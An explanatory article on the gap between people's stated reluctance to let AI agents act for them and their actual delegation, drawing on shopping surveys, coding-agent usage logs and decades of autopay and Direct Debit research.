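# Stated reluctance and actual delegation to autonomous agents

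## What counts as delegating an action, and how can words and conduct be compared?

Stated reluctance and actual delegation are two measures of how willing people are to let software act for them, and they often give different results. A person might tell a pollster that no software may spend their money, yet have the rent, electricity and phone bills on autopay, so that a bank's computer moves the money every month without further approval. Most people give similarly cautious answers in surveys about AI, but a great many also use autopay, robo-advisers (services that choose and rebalance a client's investments by algorithm), trading programs, or cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises. Anyone forecasting how quickly people will hand payments, trades and similar actions to AI has to decide how much weight to give each measure.

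The person on autopay may have taken "software" to mean a chatbot with access to their credit card, so they may not have contradicted themselves. We need some definitions to tell a real inconsistency from a sloppy comparison.

### Delegation, agents and consequential actions

Delegation means letting another person or a system carry out an action on one's behalf. Advice alone does not count, so someone who reads a recommendation and then places the order has not delegated anything. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI agents may access, starts from contract law, where delegation is the transfer of contractual duties from one party to another. It adds that the person delegating can limit the delegation, for instance by restricting it to one region, setting an end date, or requiring several people to approve.

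*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation more narrowly. It argues that delegating means assigning authority and responsibility as well as work, and it normally reserves the term for tasks more complex than a simple subroutine, so autopay would barely qualify. The broader sense is more useful for comparing what people say with what they do, because an autopay customer has stopped making the payment themselves, however simple the program that now makes it.

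An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. This is close to the working definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage logs by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges in the study that there is no agreed definition.

A consequential action is one that would do serious harm if done wrong or is hard to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues treat these as separate traits of a task, criticality and reversibility. Executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider are hard to undo, while drafting the email or flagging the database entry is easy to undo. A mistake can be minor but irreversible, such as a small payment to the wrong account that can't be recovered.

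Most of what agents do is not consequential in this sense. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. A user could therefore let an agent take nearly all its steps unsupervised and still check every consequential one. But consequential actions are harder to identify in practice than to define. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, point out that an agent told to ask before consequential actions must first recognise them, and may not do so reliably.

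### Four levels of autonomy

How far a system may go alone is its level of autonomy. Four levels are enough for most comparisons, and buying a pair of shoes illustrates them all:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends a pair; the user buys it |
| Act after approval | Fills in the order and waits for the user to confirm |
| Act within set limits | Buys the chosen pair once the price falls below $100 |
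| Act freely | Decides when the user needs shoes, picks them and pays |

Delegation begins at the second level. The third example comes from AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, part of the documentation for a payment standard for AI shopping agents. The standard's specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two modes that match the middle rows. If the user is present, they see and approve the exact checkout. If the user will be absent, they first approve constraints, and the agent then assembles and signs a purchase that must fit them.

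Other scales divide the range differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the SAE levels for driving automation as a later case that shaped regulation. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These names can mislead anyone comparing studies. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, lists one on which the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it.

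Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can make a very capable agent stop before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. So testing what an agent can do doesn't show how much autonomy a user allows it.

"Freely" needs a qualification, because few people grant an agent Feng and colleagues' top level of autonomy, at which the user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto-approve setting that lets it act without asking the user to confirm each step, but the user can interrupt at any time. Experienced users, who had stopped approving each step in advance, interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

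### When conduct reveals a preference

A stated preference is what people say they want or would do, usually in a survey. A revealed preference is what observers infer people want from what they choose when the choice is real. The idea of revealed preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. It is appealing because a person who pays for something presumably wants it, while saying you want something takes little effort.

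Delegating an action shows a preference for delegation only if the person knew there was a choice, had a real alternative, and could easily change the setting. A driver whose new car came with lane-keeping switched on may not know it can be turned off. If a landlord accepts only automatic payment, a tenant's use of it shows only that they wanted the flat.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, give evidence that makes economists wary of inferring preferences directly from choices. Four companies changed the default in their retirement savings plans, meaning the option that applies when an employee makes no choice. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after starting work. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were in the plan at the same point. The change in default is unlikely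 to have doubled new employees' desire to save.

This is awkward because, on paper, those employees could easily opt out. Beshears and colleagues attribute much of the effect to procrastination and to a belief that whoever set the default was recommending it. "Cheaply" therefore has to cover attention as well as money and time. The researchers also warn about choices that are complicated, unfamiliar, or heavily marketed, and choices about AI agents can easily be all three.

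Changing a default setting is better evidence of a person's attitude to delegation than keeping it. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting, so a person who turns on auto-approve has done so deliberately. A person who leaves it off may be cautious, or may never have opened the settings.

### The stated-actual gap

The stated-actual gap is the share of people who delegate an action minus the share who said they would. If 30% of a group said yes and 45% go on to delegate, the gap is +15 percentage points. If only 10% do, it is −20 points. The sign matters because there is evidence of gaps in both directions. Developers let coding agents act freely more often than their stated caution suggests, while most shoppers who said they were open to buying through a chatbot did not do it. A gap of zero does not prove that people did what they said, because ten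 people who said yes but did not delegate cancel out ten who said no but did. Detecting these mismatches requires a study that follows individuals.

Subtracting one share from the other is meaningful only if both describe the same people, the same action, the same level of autonomy and the same period. Social psychologists learned most of this through mistakes. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) recounts a 1934 study in which Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, whom nearly every hotel and restaurant served courteously. When LaPiere then wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race as guests", almost all that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk, as a critic pointed out in 1973, but for decades the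 result looked like proof that attitudes and behaviour have little to do with each other.

The letter also asked about a whole category of people, whereas the desk clerk faced two particular guests. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, reviewed the research and found strong links between attitudes and behaviour only where the two measures matched on at least the action and its target. Later studies fit the pattern. Among managers in an exercise programme, the intention to exercise over the next year correlated at only 0.21 with how often they did the specific exercise they had been set (1 would be a perfect correlation). Pregnant women's attitudes to breastfeeding, which matched the behaviour much more closely, correlated at 0.67 with how they fed their babies. "Would you trust AI with your finances?" is too general in the same way as the managers' intention to exercise,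 so it is a poor guide to whether someone will let an agent renew their car insurance.

Delegation adds the level of autonomy to the list. A person who objects to agents buying things without approval, and then uses a shopping agent that waits for them to approve a purchase by tapping the screen, is being consistent.

The time between a statement and the action matters because intentions predict behaviour less well as that time grows. In one reanalysis that Ajzen and colleagues cite, intentions to use condoms correlated with behaviour at 0.60 after a month and at 0.12 after a year. Agents and their users also change within a year. Anthropic's newer users ran Claude Code on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Comparing a survey of beginners with logs from experienced users would therefore show a gap between words and conduct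 even if nobody had misreported.

Even when what people say and what they do are compared over the same action, the gap between them can be misread. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that turning guests away by letter is easier than doing it to their faces, so a mildly prejudiced innkeeper could do the first and not the second without any change of mind. Similarly, refusing software in a survey takes no effort, while refusing autopay means paying bills by hand every month. Ajzen and colleagues think Campbell's account cannot explain every case. In one experiment, people who promised a hypothetical donation and then withheld a real one held attitudes just as favourable as those who paid.

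### Counting the right people

The most common mistake is to compare a survey of all adults with logs that cover only an agent's users. Suppose a survey finds that 11% of adults are willing to let an AI agent act freely, and one agent's logs show that 40% of its users let it do so. Comparing the two figures makes people seem to delegate more than they admit, by 29 percentage points.

If only 5% of adults use the agent, then out of 1,000 adults, 50 are users and 20 let it act freely, while 110 said they were willing to. That is 2% of adults, against 11% who said they would. The gap is now −9 points, so actual delegation no longer appears to exceed stated willingness.

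That figure is not conclusive, because many of the 110 may never have had the chance to delegate. The better denominator is the eligible population, meaning the people who have access to a product and a use for it. If 200 of the 1,000 are eligible, 10% of them delegate freely, and the right comparison is with what those 200 told the pollster. The survey does not report their answers separately, or those of the 50 users. The gap for users is 40 minus 100, or −60 points, if all 50 were among the willing, and +40 if none were. The two headline figures therefore don't show whether the gap for users is positive or negative, which can be settled only by asking the people whose behaviour is in the log.

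In a survey of 1,260 social scientists, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. A measure of how much freedom users give coding agents would cover only that 20%, who are probably the most enthusiastic.

### Self-reports and logs

Studies often measure "actual" behaviour with another survey question. Self-reported use is what people recall doing, while logged use is what a device or company recorded. Phone studies offer the best check on how closely the two agree. In *Likes and impulsivity*, a study of smartphone habits, 71% of participants overestimated their screen time, 17% underestimated it, and 12% picked the right range. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of self-reports came within 5% of the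 logged time. Recall is more accurate over short periods. Among 495 adolescents in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, reports of recent social media use did not differ significantly from the logs, but reports covering the past year did.

People remember whether they have autopay more easily than how many hours they spend on their phones, so these error rates probably overstate the errors in answers to yes-or-no questions. They are a better guide to errors in reports of how often someone lets an agent act unchecked.

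Logs also have gaps. Anthropic sees only its own models' traffic, cannot always tell a real trade from a simulated one, and may miss a human who reviews the work later. Its auto-approve figures count sessions, so they don't directly measure how many people delegate. Nor do logs include users' past answers to pollsters.

### Fixed rules and judgement

Autopay and an AI agent can both move money without asking, but autopay follows a fixed rule that the customer knows beforehand. US regulations class autopay as a "preauthorized electronic fund transfer", which the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, defines as one the customer authorises in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals. The official interpretation from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB, 2016) adds that the customer takes no further action to start each payment. The amount may vary with the bill.

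An agent has to work out what to do. The European Commission's *Recital 12* page, which explains what counts as an AI system under the EU's AI Act, treats the capacity to infer as the key characteristic and excludes systems that automatically execute rules written solely by people. AP2's designers draw a similar line for payments. They assume that a language model, whose output can vary between runs, will do the shopping, and they require deterministic code to check the purchase against the user's limits. They also treat the agent as a potential attacker, a precaution with no obvious counterpart in a standing order for rent.

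This difference is separate from the level of autonomy. Autopay acts without case-by-case approval but exercises no judgement, while an agent that needs approval before it buys anything may have used a good deal of judgement in choosing the items. Autopay customers delegate the task of paying but still decide whom to pay. Even universal use of autopay would therefore be little evidence of how many people would let software make that decision too.

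Every historical precedent for AI agents has some version of this problem, to varying degrees. A trading program that sells when a share falls to a set price is similar to autopay. A robo-adviser picks the investments, usually by a method its firm has fixed in advance. Driver assistance is closer to an agent because the car has to interpret sensor data, but the driver must keep watching the road.

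## What do people say they would let an AI agent do?

Pollsters who ask about AI agents usually ask about shopping, a familiar task that involves real money and choices that a fixed rule can't make. Their results differ widely. In July 2026, the marketing agency Croud (2026) reported that 69% of Americans were open to AI buying things for them without approval. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports that four months later, the digital identity company Signicat found 69% of consumers uncomfortable with letting AI make purchases for them. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm Accenture, put the share of consumers open to autonomous shopping at 9%.

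It is unlikely that public opinion swung that far within a year. Most of the spread comes from differences between the questions.

### From searching to paying

People become less willing as the software gets closer to their money. The market research company Ipsos has the cleanest evidence, because it asked the same people about a whole list of shopping tasks. In March 2026 it surveyed 7,954 people in 15 countries, all of whom had heard of AI tools. The question was whether they had used, or would consider using, tools such as ChatGPT for each task. Wilson (2026), in *Shopping with AI*, gives the results, which look like this when sorted into search, choice and payment:

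| Step | Task | Use or would consider | Would not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Research products before buying | 70% | 22% |
| Search | Compare prices across retailers | 68% | 23% |
| Choice | Plan purchases within a budget | 56% | 33% |
| Choice | Create shopping lists | 51% | 38% |
| Payment | Buy automatically when a price drops | 54% | 35% |
| Payment | Buy items automatically | 33% | 52% |

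The fall is uneven. Slightly more people would let AI buy something when its price drops than would let it write a shopping list. A purchase triggered by price follows a rule, and the shopper has presumably already picked the item, so it is closer to autopay than to an agent using its judgement. Without the price trigger, acceptance is 21 points lower. Answers also differ by country. In China, 66% of respondents use or would consider automatic purchasing, compared with only 16% in Japan and Canada.

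Accenture surveyed 25,590 people online in 16 countries in January 2026, with questions that roughly match the levels of autonomy. 74% would tell an agent to carry out a specific task, such as renewing a subscription. 32% would let the agent choose a product within a budget but approve the payment themselves, and 9% would let it choose and pay. The 9% agreed to less than full autonomy, because Accenture describes an agent acting "within defined boundaries", for example buying groceries for up to $200 a week.

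The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) found a similar drop among 322 US consumers in January 2026. For household supplies, 31% would let AI narrow the options, but the share who would let it make the purchase decision was no higher than 11% for any category of goods. Gartner's press release doesn't give the exact question, and with so few respondents the 11% could easily be off by three points either way.

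### Why the answers run from 9% to 69%

Croud's 69% is the share of 2,000 US adults who said they would let AI make at least one of ten kinds of purchase without approval. Subscriptions got the highest share for any single kind, at 27%, and new insurance policies got the lowest, at 21%. Gartner's 11% is also for a single category, so it should be compared with Croud's 27%. An "at least one" figure tends to rise as the pollster lists more categories, even if nobody's views change. When Croud ran the same survey in the UK, its "at least one" figure was 56%.

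The share of people willing to let AI buy things also depends on whether conditional answers count. Wilson reports that in a separate Ipsos poll of 1,500 US adults in February 2026, 15% would give AI full autonomy to buy. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* puts that share at 27% for Gen Z and 4% for Gen X and younger boomers. Another 557 people, about 37% of the sample, would let AI buy depending on the product or the cost. If they count as willing, about 52% would let AI buy something without approval.

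Wilson also writes that 48% would allow AI purchases under $50 without approval. This is 48% of the 557, or about 18% of everyone polled, and Wilson may also have misread the figure. The shares for the five price bands add up to 95%, which suggests that each person picked the highest price they would accept. If so, nearly everyone in that group would accept a very cheap purchase, and 24%, not the 16% Wilson gives, would accept one of $100 or more.

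Some survey questions leave it unclear whether the user gets to approve the purchase. eMarketer's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* cites a YouGov survey in which 45% of Gen X were at least somewhat likely to let agents buy things for them. Ipsos's figure for the same generation was 4%, but Ipsos specified that the agent would buy without approval. YouGov's wording, as eMarketer reports it, did not specify this. Among YouGov's likely adopters, 28% said they would need to approve every purchase, whatever the amount.

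Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults surveyed in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent that pays autonomously, even if they could set limits and rules in advance. Forrester gives no figure for an agent without limits, so the limits may have made some people more comfortable.

In Croud's results, the type of purchase matters less than whether the user approves it. Only 6 points separate the most and least accepted categories, while adding user approval raises acceptance by between 7 points (insurance renewals) and 19 points (groceries). Accenture's figures for autonomous purchasing range from 7% for the least accepted type of purchase to 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and utilities. For insurance and utilities, respondents may be thinking of something like the autopay they already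 have.

Pollsters also ask different questions, some about what people prefer and others about what they would consider. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* surveyed 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan and found that 77% preferred human approval before an agent acts. Only one in ten were fully comfortable with agents acting independently, including on financial decisions. Yet 66% of Ipsos's respondents in China already used automatic purchasing or would consider it. The samples differ, but the results are compatible regardless, because someone can prefer to be asked and still be willing to let an agent act without asking.

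*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on the sixth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which survey people around the world about AI. Of more than a thousand participants, about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, even if asking made the agents slower. This is better evidence than a preference for approval with no stated drawback, but it doesn't show how people would feel after dozens of requests in a day.

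Some reluctance may be about data security rather than delegation. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested. Since they had already decided to buy in this scenario, they may have been worried about handing over the card details. Only 15% would share financial information with an agent, and the most common fears were scammers gaining access and the agent leaking personal data.

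### Who asks, and whom they ask

Many online polls draw on people who have signed up to take surveys, and those people may be keener on technology than the average adult. A probability sample avoids much of this problem because the pollster selects households at random. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) used a probability sample of 4,073 US adults. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed them in September and October 2025, a few by phone.

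NORC asked how comfortable people would be with an AI agent doing five things for them "without needing your approval each time":

- The most popular was moving money between the person's own accounts to avoid fees, with which 32% were comfortable.
- The least popular was applying for a loan or credit card, with which 74% were uncomfortable.
- For buying routine products that were running low, 64% were uncomfortable and 12% were unsure, which leaves about 24% comfortable.

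Consumer Reports' 24% is close to Croud's 26% for household essentials, even though Consumer Reports is a nonprofit that campaigns for consumers and Croud advises brands on AI shopping. A reasonable estimate is therefore that about a quarter of US adults say they would let AI make one kind of routine purchase without asking each time. Gartner's 11% is well below that, perhaps because "make purchase decisions" sounds like giving up more control than restocking household essentials.

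Even when a poll is carefully worded, people may not have an agent in mind when they answer. Consumer Reports explained that agents do more than follow fixed rules, then asked people whether they had ever used one in a financial service, not counting transfers on a preset schedule. Only 1% said yes, and most of them described routine automation such as overdraft protection and automatic transfers. Another 29% were unsure. In SEON's survey, 68% said they used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. The two questions covered different activities and were asked about a year apart, but many of SEON's respondents were probably counting ordinary chatbots.

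Companies with a commercial interest in the subject paid for many of the other polls. Croud sells a tool that shows brands how AI models describe them, Omnisend sells marketing software to online shops, and Accenture advises retailers on selling to agents. All three lead with high numbers. Accenture's report opens by reporting that 74% of people would rather have an AI agent than their best friend buy something for them, which is hard to reconcile with the 9% who would let an agent shop autonomously.

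Companies that sell security tend to emphasise unease, including SEON, Signicat and Sumsub (the identity-verification company that commissioned the Blackbox survey). Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, found that 55% of US and UK consumers were uncomfortable with agents making purchases for them, according to MarTech Series. Consumer Reports, which doesn't sell fraud prevention, also found plenty of unease, but a sponsor can choose both the survey question and the headline number.

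University researchers have less of a commercial stake, but their questions may not be about delegation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. In those cases, an institution uses AI to decide about someone else. A person could object to an algorithm refusing them a mortgage and still be happy for an agent to find them a cheaper mortgage.

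### What workers want agents to do

Shao and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). On balance, workers wanted agents to automate 46% of the tasks. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work.

The researchers also asked workers how much human involvement they wanted, on a five-level scale from the AI doing the task alone to the AI needing a person involved throughout. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. On nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

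The 46% is a share of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with Accenture's 9% or Croud's 69%, which are shares of people. It does show that a question about "letting AI do your job" would be too general, like the question about trusting AI with your finances. A tax preparer might gladly hand over the appointment calendar but not the tax return.

### How quickly do the answers change?

Omnisend reported the sharpest change. HomePage News' *Survey Foretells Future of Brands Marketing to AI Agents* (2026) says the company found that US shoppers' openness to AI handling checkout rose from 34% to 80% in a year. The rise may not reflect a real change of mind, because the survey question appears to have changed.

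In February 2025, Omnisend (2025) found that 66% of consumers would refuse to let AI make purchases for them "even if they get a better deal", leaving 34% who would not refuse. In January 2026, the polling company Cint surveyed 1,072 US consumers for Omnisend about how comfortable they were with AI completing purchases. At the two ends of the scale, 20% were not comfortable at all and 8% were fully comfortable, according to Practical Ecommerce. The 80% figure seems to include everyone outside that 20%.

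That group is very broad and appears to include people who would require final approval (29% of respondents) and people who would allow only small purchases (22%), though the two may overlap. A shopper who insists on approving every order could have refused in 2025 and counted as open in 2026 without changing their mind. The share who were mostly or fully comfortable with AI carrying out transactions independently fell from 34% the year before to 29%.

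The timing also suggests that much of the rise came from the change in wording. Chief Marketer's *Omnisend Survey* covers a round in July 2025, when 32% of 1,224 US shoppers were reluctant to let AI help with transactions. Most of the rise had happened by then, within five months of the first survey, and "help" is a much milder word than "make purchases". Over the next six months, openness in the US rose from 68% to 80%. In Canada it rose from 68% in August 2025 to 74% in early 2026, according to Retail Insider's *Omnisend Study* (2026). A rise of 6 to 12 points in half a year would still be fast, if Omnisend kept the question the same between those rounds. But Riskified compared its own polls from the end of 2025 and the start of 2026 and found that consumers had become more worried about fraud, security and who is accountable when an agent buys something.

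## What did people do when they could let bills pay themselves?

Most people who answer polls about AI agents have to imagine using one, but autopay is already familiar. Households in the US and the UK have been able to pay their bills automatically for decades, and there are good records of how many have done so.

### How autopay works

Either the biller or the customer's bank can start an automatic payment. If the biller starts it, the customer has given the biller card or bank details and permission to collect, and the biller takes the money when the bill is due. Direct Debit, the main UK system, works this way. If the bank starts it, usually through a standing order in the UK, the bank sends the money to the payee at the times the customer has set.

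A standing order sends the same amount each time until the customer changes it. A payment pulled by the biller can change with the bill, so if a family's electricity bill doubles in January, so does the withdrawal. The family no longer chooses the day it pays or has to approve the amount before the money leaves. With a fixed mortgage payment, it gives up only the timing, because it already knows the amount.

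Americans are less likely to automate bills that vary. *Consumer Payment Choice for Bill Payments* (Greene and Stavins, 2020) analysed a Federal Reserve survey in which 2,793 US adults recorded every payment they made over three days in October 2017. People were more likely to automate mortgage and insurance payments, which are usually fixed, than utility, healthcare and credit card bills.

### How many bills pay themselves?

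UK payers made 5.03 billion Direct Debits in 2025, according to *Bacs Processing Statistics 2025* (2026), published by Pay.UK, which runs the system. Some of the payers were businesses, but these household bills alone account for over a third of the total:

| Bill | Direct Debits in 2025 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 648 |
| Gas, electricity and other household fuel | 304 |
| Council tax | 232 |
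| Subscription TV, broadband and cable phone | 194 |
| Water | 188 |
| TV licence | 157 |
| Mortgage | 68 |
| Rent | 10 |

Direct Debit has grown steadily without taking a larger share of payments. Access PaySuite's *Number of Direct Debit transactions expected to grow by 2026* (2022) gives a total of 4.1 billion for 2016, about 11% of all UK payments that year. In 2025 the share was about 10%, based on the total of 49.7 billion payments in Payment Expert's *Faster Payments now UK’s second most-used payment method* (2026). The number of Direct Debits still grew faster than the trade association Payments UK had expected. It forecast 4.4 billion for 2026, but there were already 4.9 billion in 2024. By then Direct Debit covered about 70% of regular bill payments, according to UK Finance figures that northeypoint cites in *Understanding UK Payments*.

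US adoption is lower and harder to track. The Atlanta Fed's *2024 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice Tables* (2025) do not separate automatic electronic payments from those people make by hand. Payments in which the consumer gives the biller a bank account number doubled, from 1.8 per person in October 2015 to 3.6 in October 2024. Payments through the bank's website or app rose only from 2.4 to 2.9.

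In the 2017 diary, which covered automation, people paid about 25% of their bills automatically. People with incomes under $25,000 automated 16% of their bills, compared with 36% for those earning $75,000 to $100,000. The research firm Datos Insights (2026) put "recurring bill setup" at 44%, up from 40% in 2023, though its method may differ from the Federal Reserve's.

Counting people gives higher figures than counting bills, because someone who automates one bill out of ten still counts as a user. American Banker's *Automatic payments exceed checks for first time* reported that 67% of US households paid some recurring bills automatically, based on a survey for MasterCard and the American Bankers Association. This appears to be the 2005 survey described in American Banker's *Card use surpasses checks for recurring bill payments* (2005). That survey covered only people with a credit or debit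 card. KUBRA's *AutoPay and Bill Payments* (2025) found that 23% of consumers automated all their bills, 59% some and 18% none, but KUBRA sells billing software and doesn't give a sample size. The headline of PYMNTS's *Nearly 60% of Americans Shun Automatic Bill Payments, Study Reveals* suggests far fewer users.

### What people said about autopay

Among the 18% of people in KUBRA's survey who automated no bills, 67% preferred to review bills before paying, 58% wanted control over the timing, and 33% worried about errors or overcharges. PYMNTS attributes much of the reluctance to income, particularly whether people can count on having the money when the payment goes out. If they can't, autopay could leave them overdrawn.

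Mantel's *Why do consumers pay bills electronically?* found that these attitudes correlated with behaviour in a survey of 1,300 US households from around 2000. The more people disliked the idea of someone automatically withdrawing money from their account, the less likely they were to pay bills electronically, with the odds falling by about a fifth for each step up the scale of dislike. People who cared more about controlling when a bill was paid were also less likely to pay electronically. Mantel adds that some people on low incomes used late payment as a cheap short-term loan, which autopay would have prevented.

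Mantel's survey can't be used to measure the gap between stated and actual use of autopay, however, because it grouped autopay with bills that people paid by hand through electronic banking. It also measured attitudes and use at the same time, so some users may have come to like autopay after trying it. No survey appears to have recorded both whether people said they would automate a bill and whether the same people later did. We therefore don't know whether people used autopay more or less than they said they would, or by how much.

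The Federal Reserve's diary comes closest to comparing how people wanted to pay their bills with how they did. People named their preferred payment method before recording their payments, then used it for only 46% of their bills. Those who paid automatically were more likely to depart from their preference. But the question was about cards, cheques, cash and bank payments, so the answers don't show whether people had wanted to automate. When people departed from their preference, they most often explained that they preferred another method for that type of bill, which suggests that the original question was too general.

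Billers also influence how people pay. *Bills Turn Consumer Payment Choice Upside Down* (Greene, 2023) notes that shops rarely restrict payment methods because the customer could still leave without buying, whereas a utility's customer has already used the electricity. Greene's power company refuses credit cards, and Greene's local government charges a fee for debit cards but not for bank transfers. Such restrictions and fees can push people towards bank payments even when they would rather pay another way.

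### What happens when people stop checking

Customers on autopay have less reason to open their bills. In *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, Sexton (2015) tested whether this made them use more electricity. The data came from a publicly owned utility in South Carolina and covered 1994 to 2010, with more than 14 million monthly records for homes and 3 million for businesses (Duke Today, *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment*, 2015). Sexton compared customers' use before and after they enrolled, with customers who hadn't enrolled as a comparison group. Autopay increased use by 4.0% in homes and by as much as 8.1% in businesses.

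Electricity use also rose by 6.7% among low-income customers who joined a scheme that spread the cost of seasonal peaks across the year. The scheme hides how much a hot month costs, even though customers can still read their bills. Part of the autopay effect may therefore come from people being less aware of the price, which can happen without automation.

Greene and Stavins think Sexton's result reflects who signs up, since people with higher incomes are more likely to use autopay and also have bigger bills. In the 2017 diary, automatic payments were slightly smaller than others on average ($222 against $256), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the averages mix mortgages with phone bills. Their objection is weak because Sexton measured changes in use, and a household that had always used a lot of electricity would not show a rise when it enrolled. A more serious objection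 is that people may enrol when their use is about to rise anyway, for example after moving to a bigger house. Sexton also infers inattention from billing records, which can't show whether anyone read the bill.

The effect is larger for credit cards. A cardholder can automate the full balance, a fixed sum or only the minimum payment. In the UK the minimum is normally the month's interest and fees plus 1% of the balance, or a fixed sum such as £5 or £25, whichever is greater. Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) found in *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* that late fees fall sharply in the first few months after someone gets a card. The whole decline came from people who responded to one late payment by setting up automatic payments.

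Paying only the minimum automatically prevents late fees but can cost more in interest. In *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments*, Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues (2021) studied UK card records from 2013 and 2014. Of the cards switched to automatic payment in that period, 46.7% were set to pay the minimum. Afterwards, missed payments on those cards fell from about 12% a month to 1%, but the share of months in which the cardholder paid only the minimum rose from 19% to 52%. Cardholders could still pay more by hand, as many had before, but they did it much less often.

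People might automate the minimum because they are short of money and plan to pay less anyway. To allow for this, the researchers compared 3,311 cards whose holders had switched to automatic minimum payments with similar cards whose holders had not. They estimate that switching reduced repayments by about 40%, though their coefficient of −0.4 is on a logarithmic scale, so the fall is closer to a third. The results were consistent for accounts where lenders had probably offered refunds to get customers to switch, which makes the switch less likely to reflect a change in the customer's finances. In a simulation that counted the late fees people avoided, the extra cost of automatic minimum payments came to 8.4% of all credit card interest and fees.

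Discouraging people from automating the minimum may not save them that much. In *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt*, Guttmankenney, Adams and colleagues ran a field experiment with a prompt that cut the share of cardholders automating the minimum from 36.9% to 9.6%. After seven payment cycles, their card debt had not fallen. Many chose an automatic payment only slightly above the minimum, while others didn't set one up and missed more payments. Some people who automate the minimum may be unable or unwilling to pay much more.

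### Refunds, discounts and cancellation

Autopay is less risky than it sounds, because payers can stop payments and have errors corrected. In the US, Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from bank accounts, lets customers stop a scheduled payment by telling the bank at least three business days ahead. It also entitles them to notice when the amount changes. If they report an error within 60 days of the statement, the bank must investigate and correct any mistake it finds. Under the UK's Direct Debit Guarantee, customers can cancel at any time, and the bank must give a full and immediate refund if it or the biller makes an error.

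In the US, these rights came well before mass adoption. Congress passed the law behind Regulation E in 1978. According to Mantel, Americans still wrote 68.8 billion cheques in 1999, while the network that handles most automatic payments from bank accounts carried only 6.2 billion payments of all kinds. Refund rights may have been necessary for autopay to spread, but they were clearly not enough to make it spread quickly. Mantel concluded that more people would pay electronically if the service came with better ways to resolve errors. Customers had by then been entitled to have errors investigated for about 20 years, so they may not have known about the right or may have expected using it to be a hassle.

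It is unclear whether Direct Debit, which is almost 60 years old (Pay.UK, *Direct Debit hits record 5 billion transactions in 2025*, 2026), became popular in the UK before or after customers had today's refund rights. Many people use it without knowing about those rights. Pay.UK's *Market perceptions of Direct Debit* (2026) found that 98% of 2,002 consumers surveyed had heard of Direct Debit, but only 58% had heard of the Direct Debit Guarantee, which provides the refunds. Satisfied users cited reliability (65%) and help with planning their finances (60%) more often than the Guarantee (51%). Still, about a fifth of those surveyed had made a claim, and 90% of those claimants described the process as positive. People who have never heard of the Guarantee may trust Direct Debit partly because refunds work for other people.

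The evidence on discounts is weaker. In Mantel's survey, people who said they would use direct payment for a 5% discount had 88% higher odds of already paying bills electronically, but this doesn't show that a discount had persuaded them to do so.

Easy cancellation probably matters too, since the few people unhappy with Direct Debit most often complained about a lack of control over cancelling or changing it. But a low cancellation rate doesn't prove that people are happy. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that cardholders rarely went back to manual payment, and point out that cardholders had little reason to, because paying by hand before the due date stopped that month's automatic payment.

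### The limits of the comparison

Autopay pays bills under a contract the payer has already agreed to. The payer knows roughly what each bill will be and who to complain to if the biller takes too much. An AI agent that chooses what to buy creates a new debt, possibly to a seller the user has never heard of.

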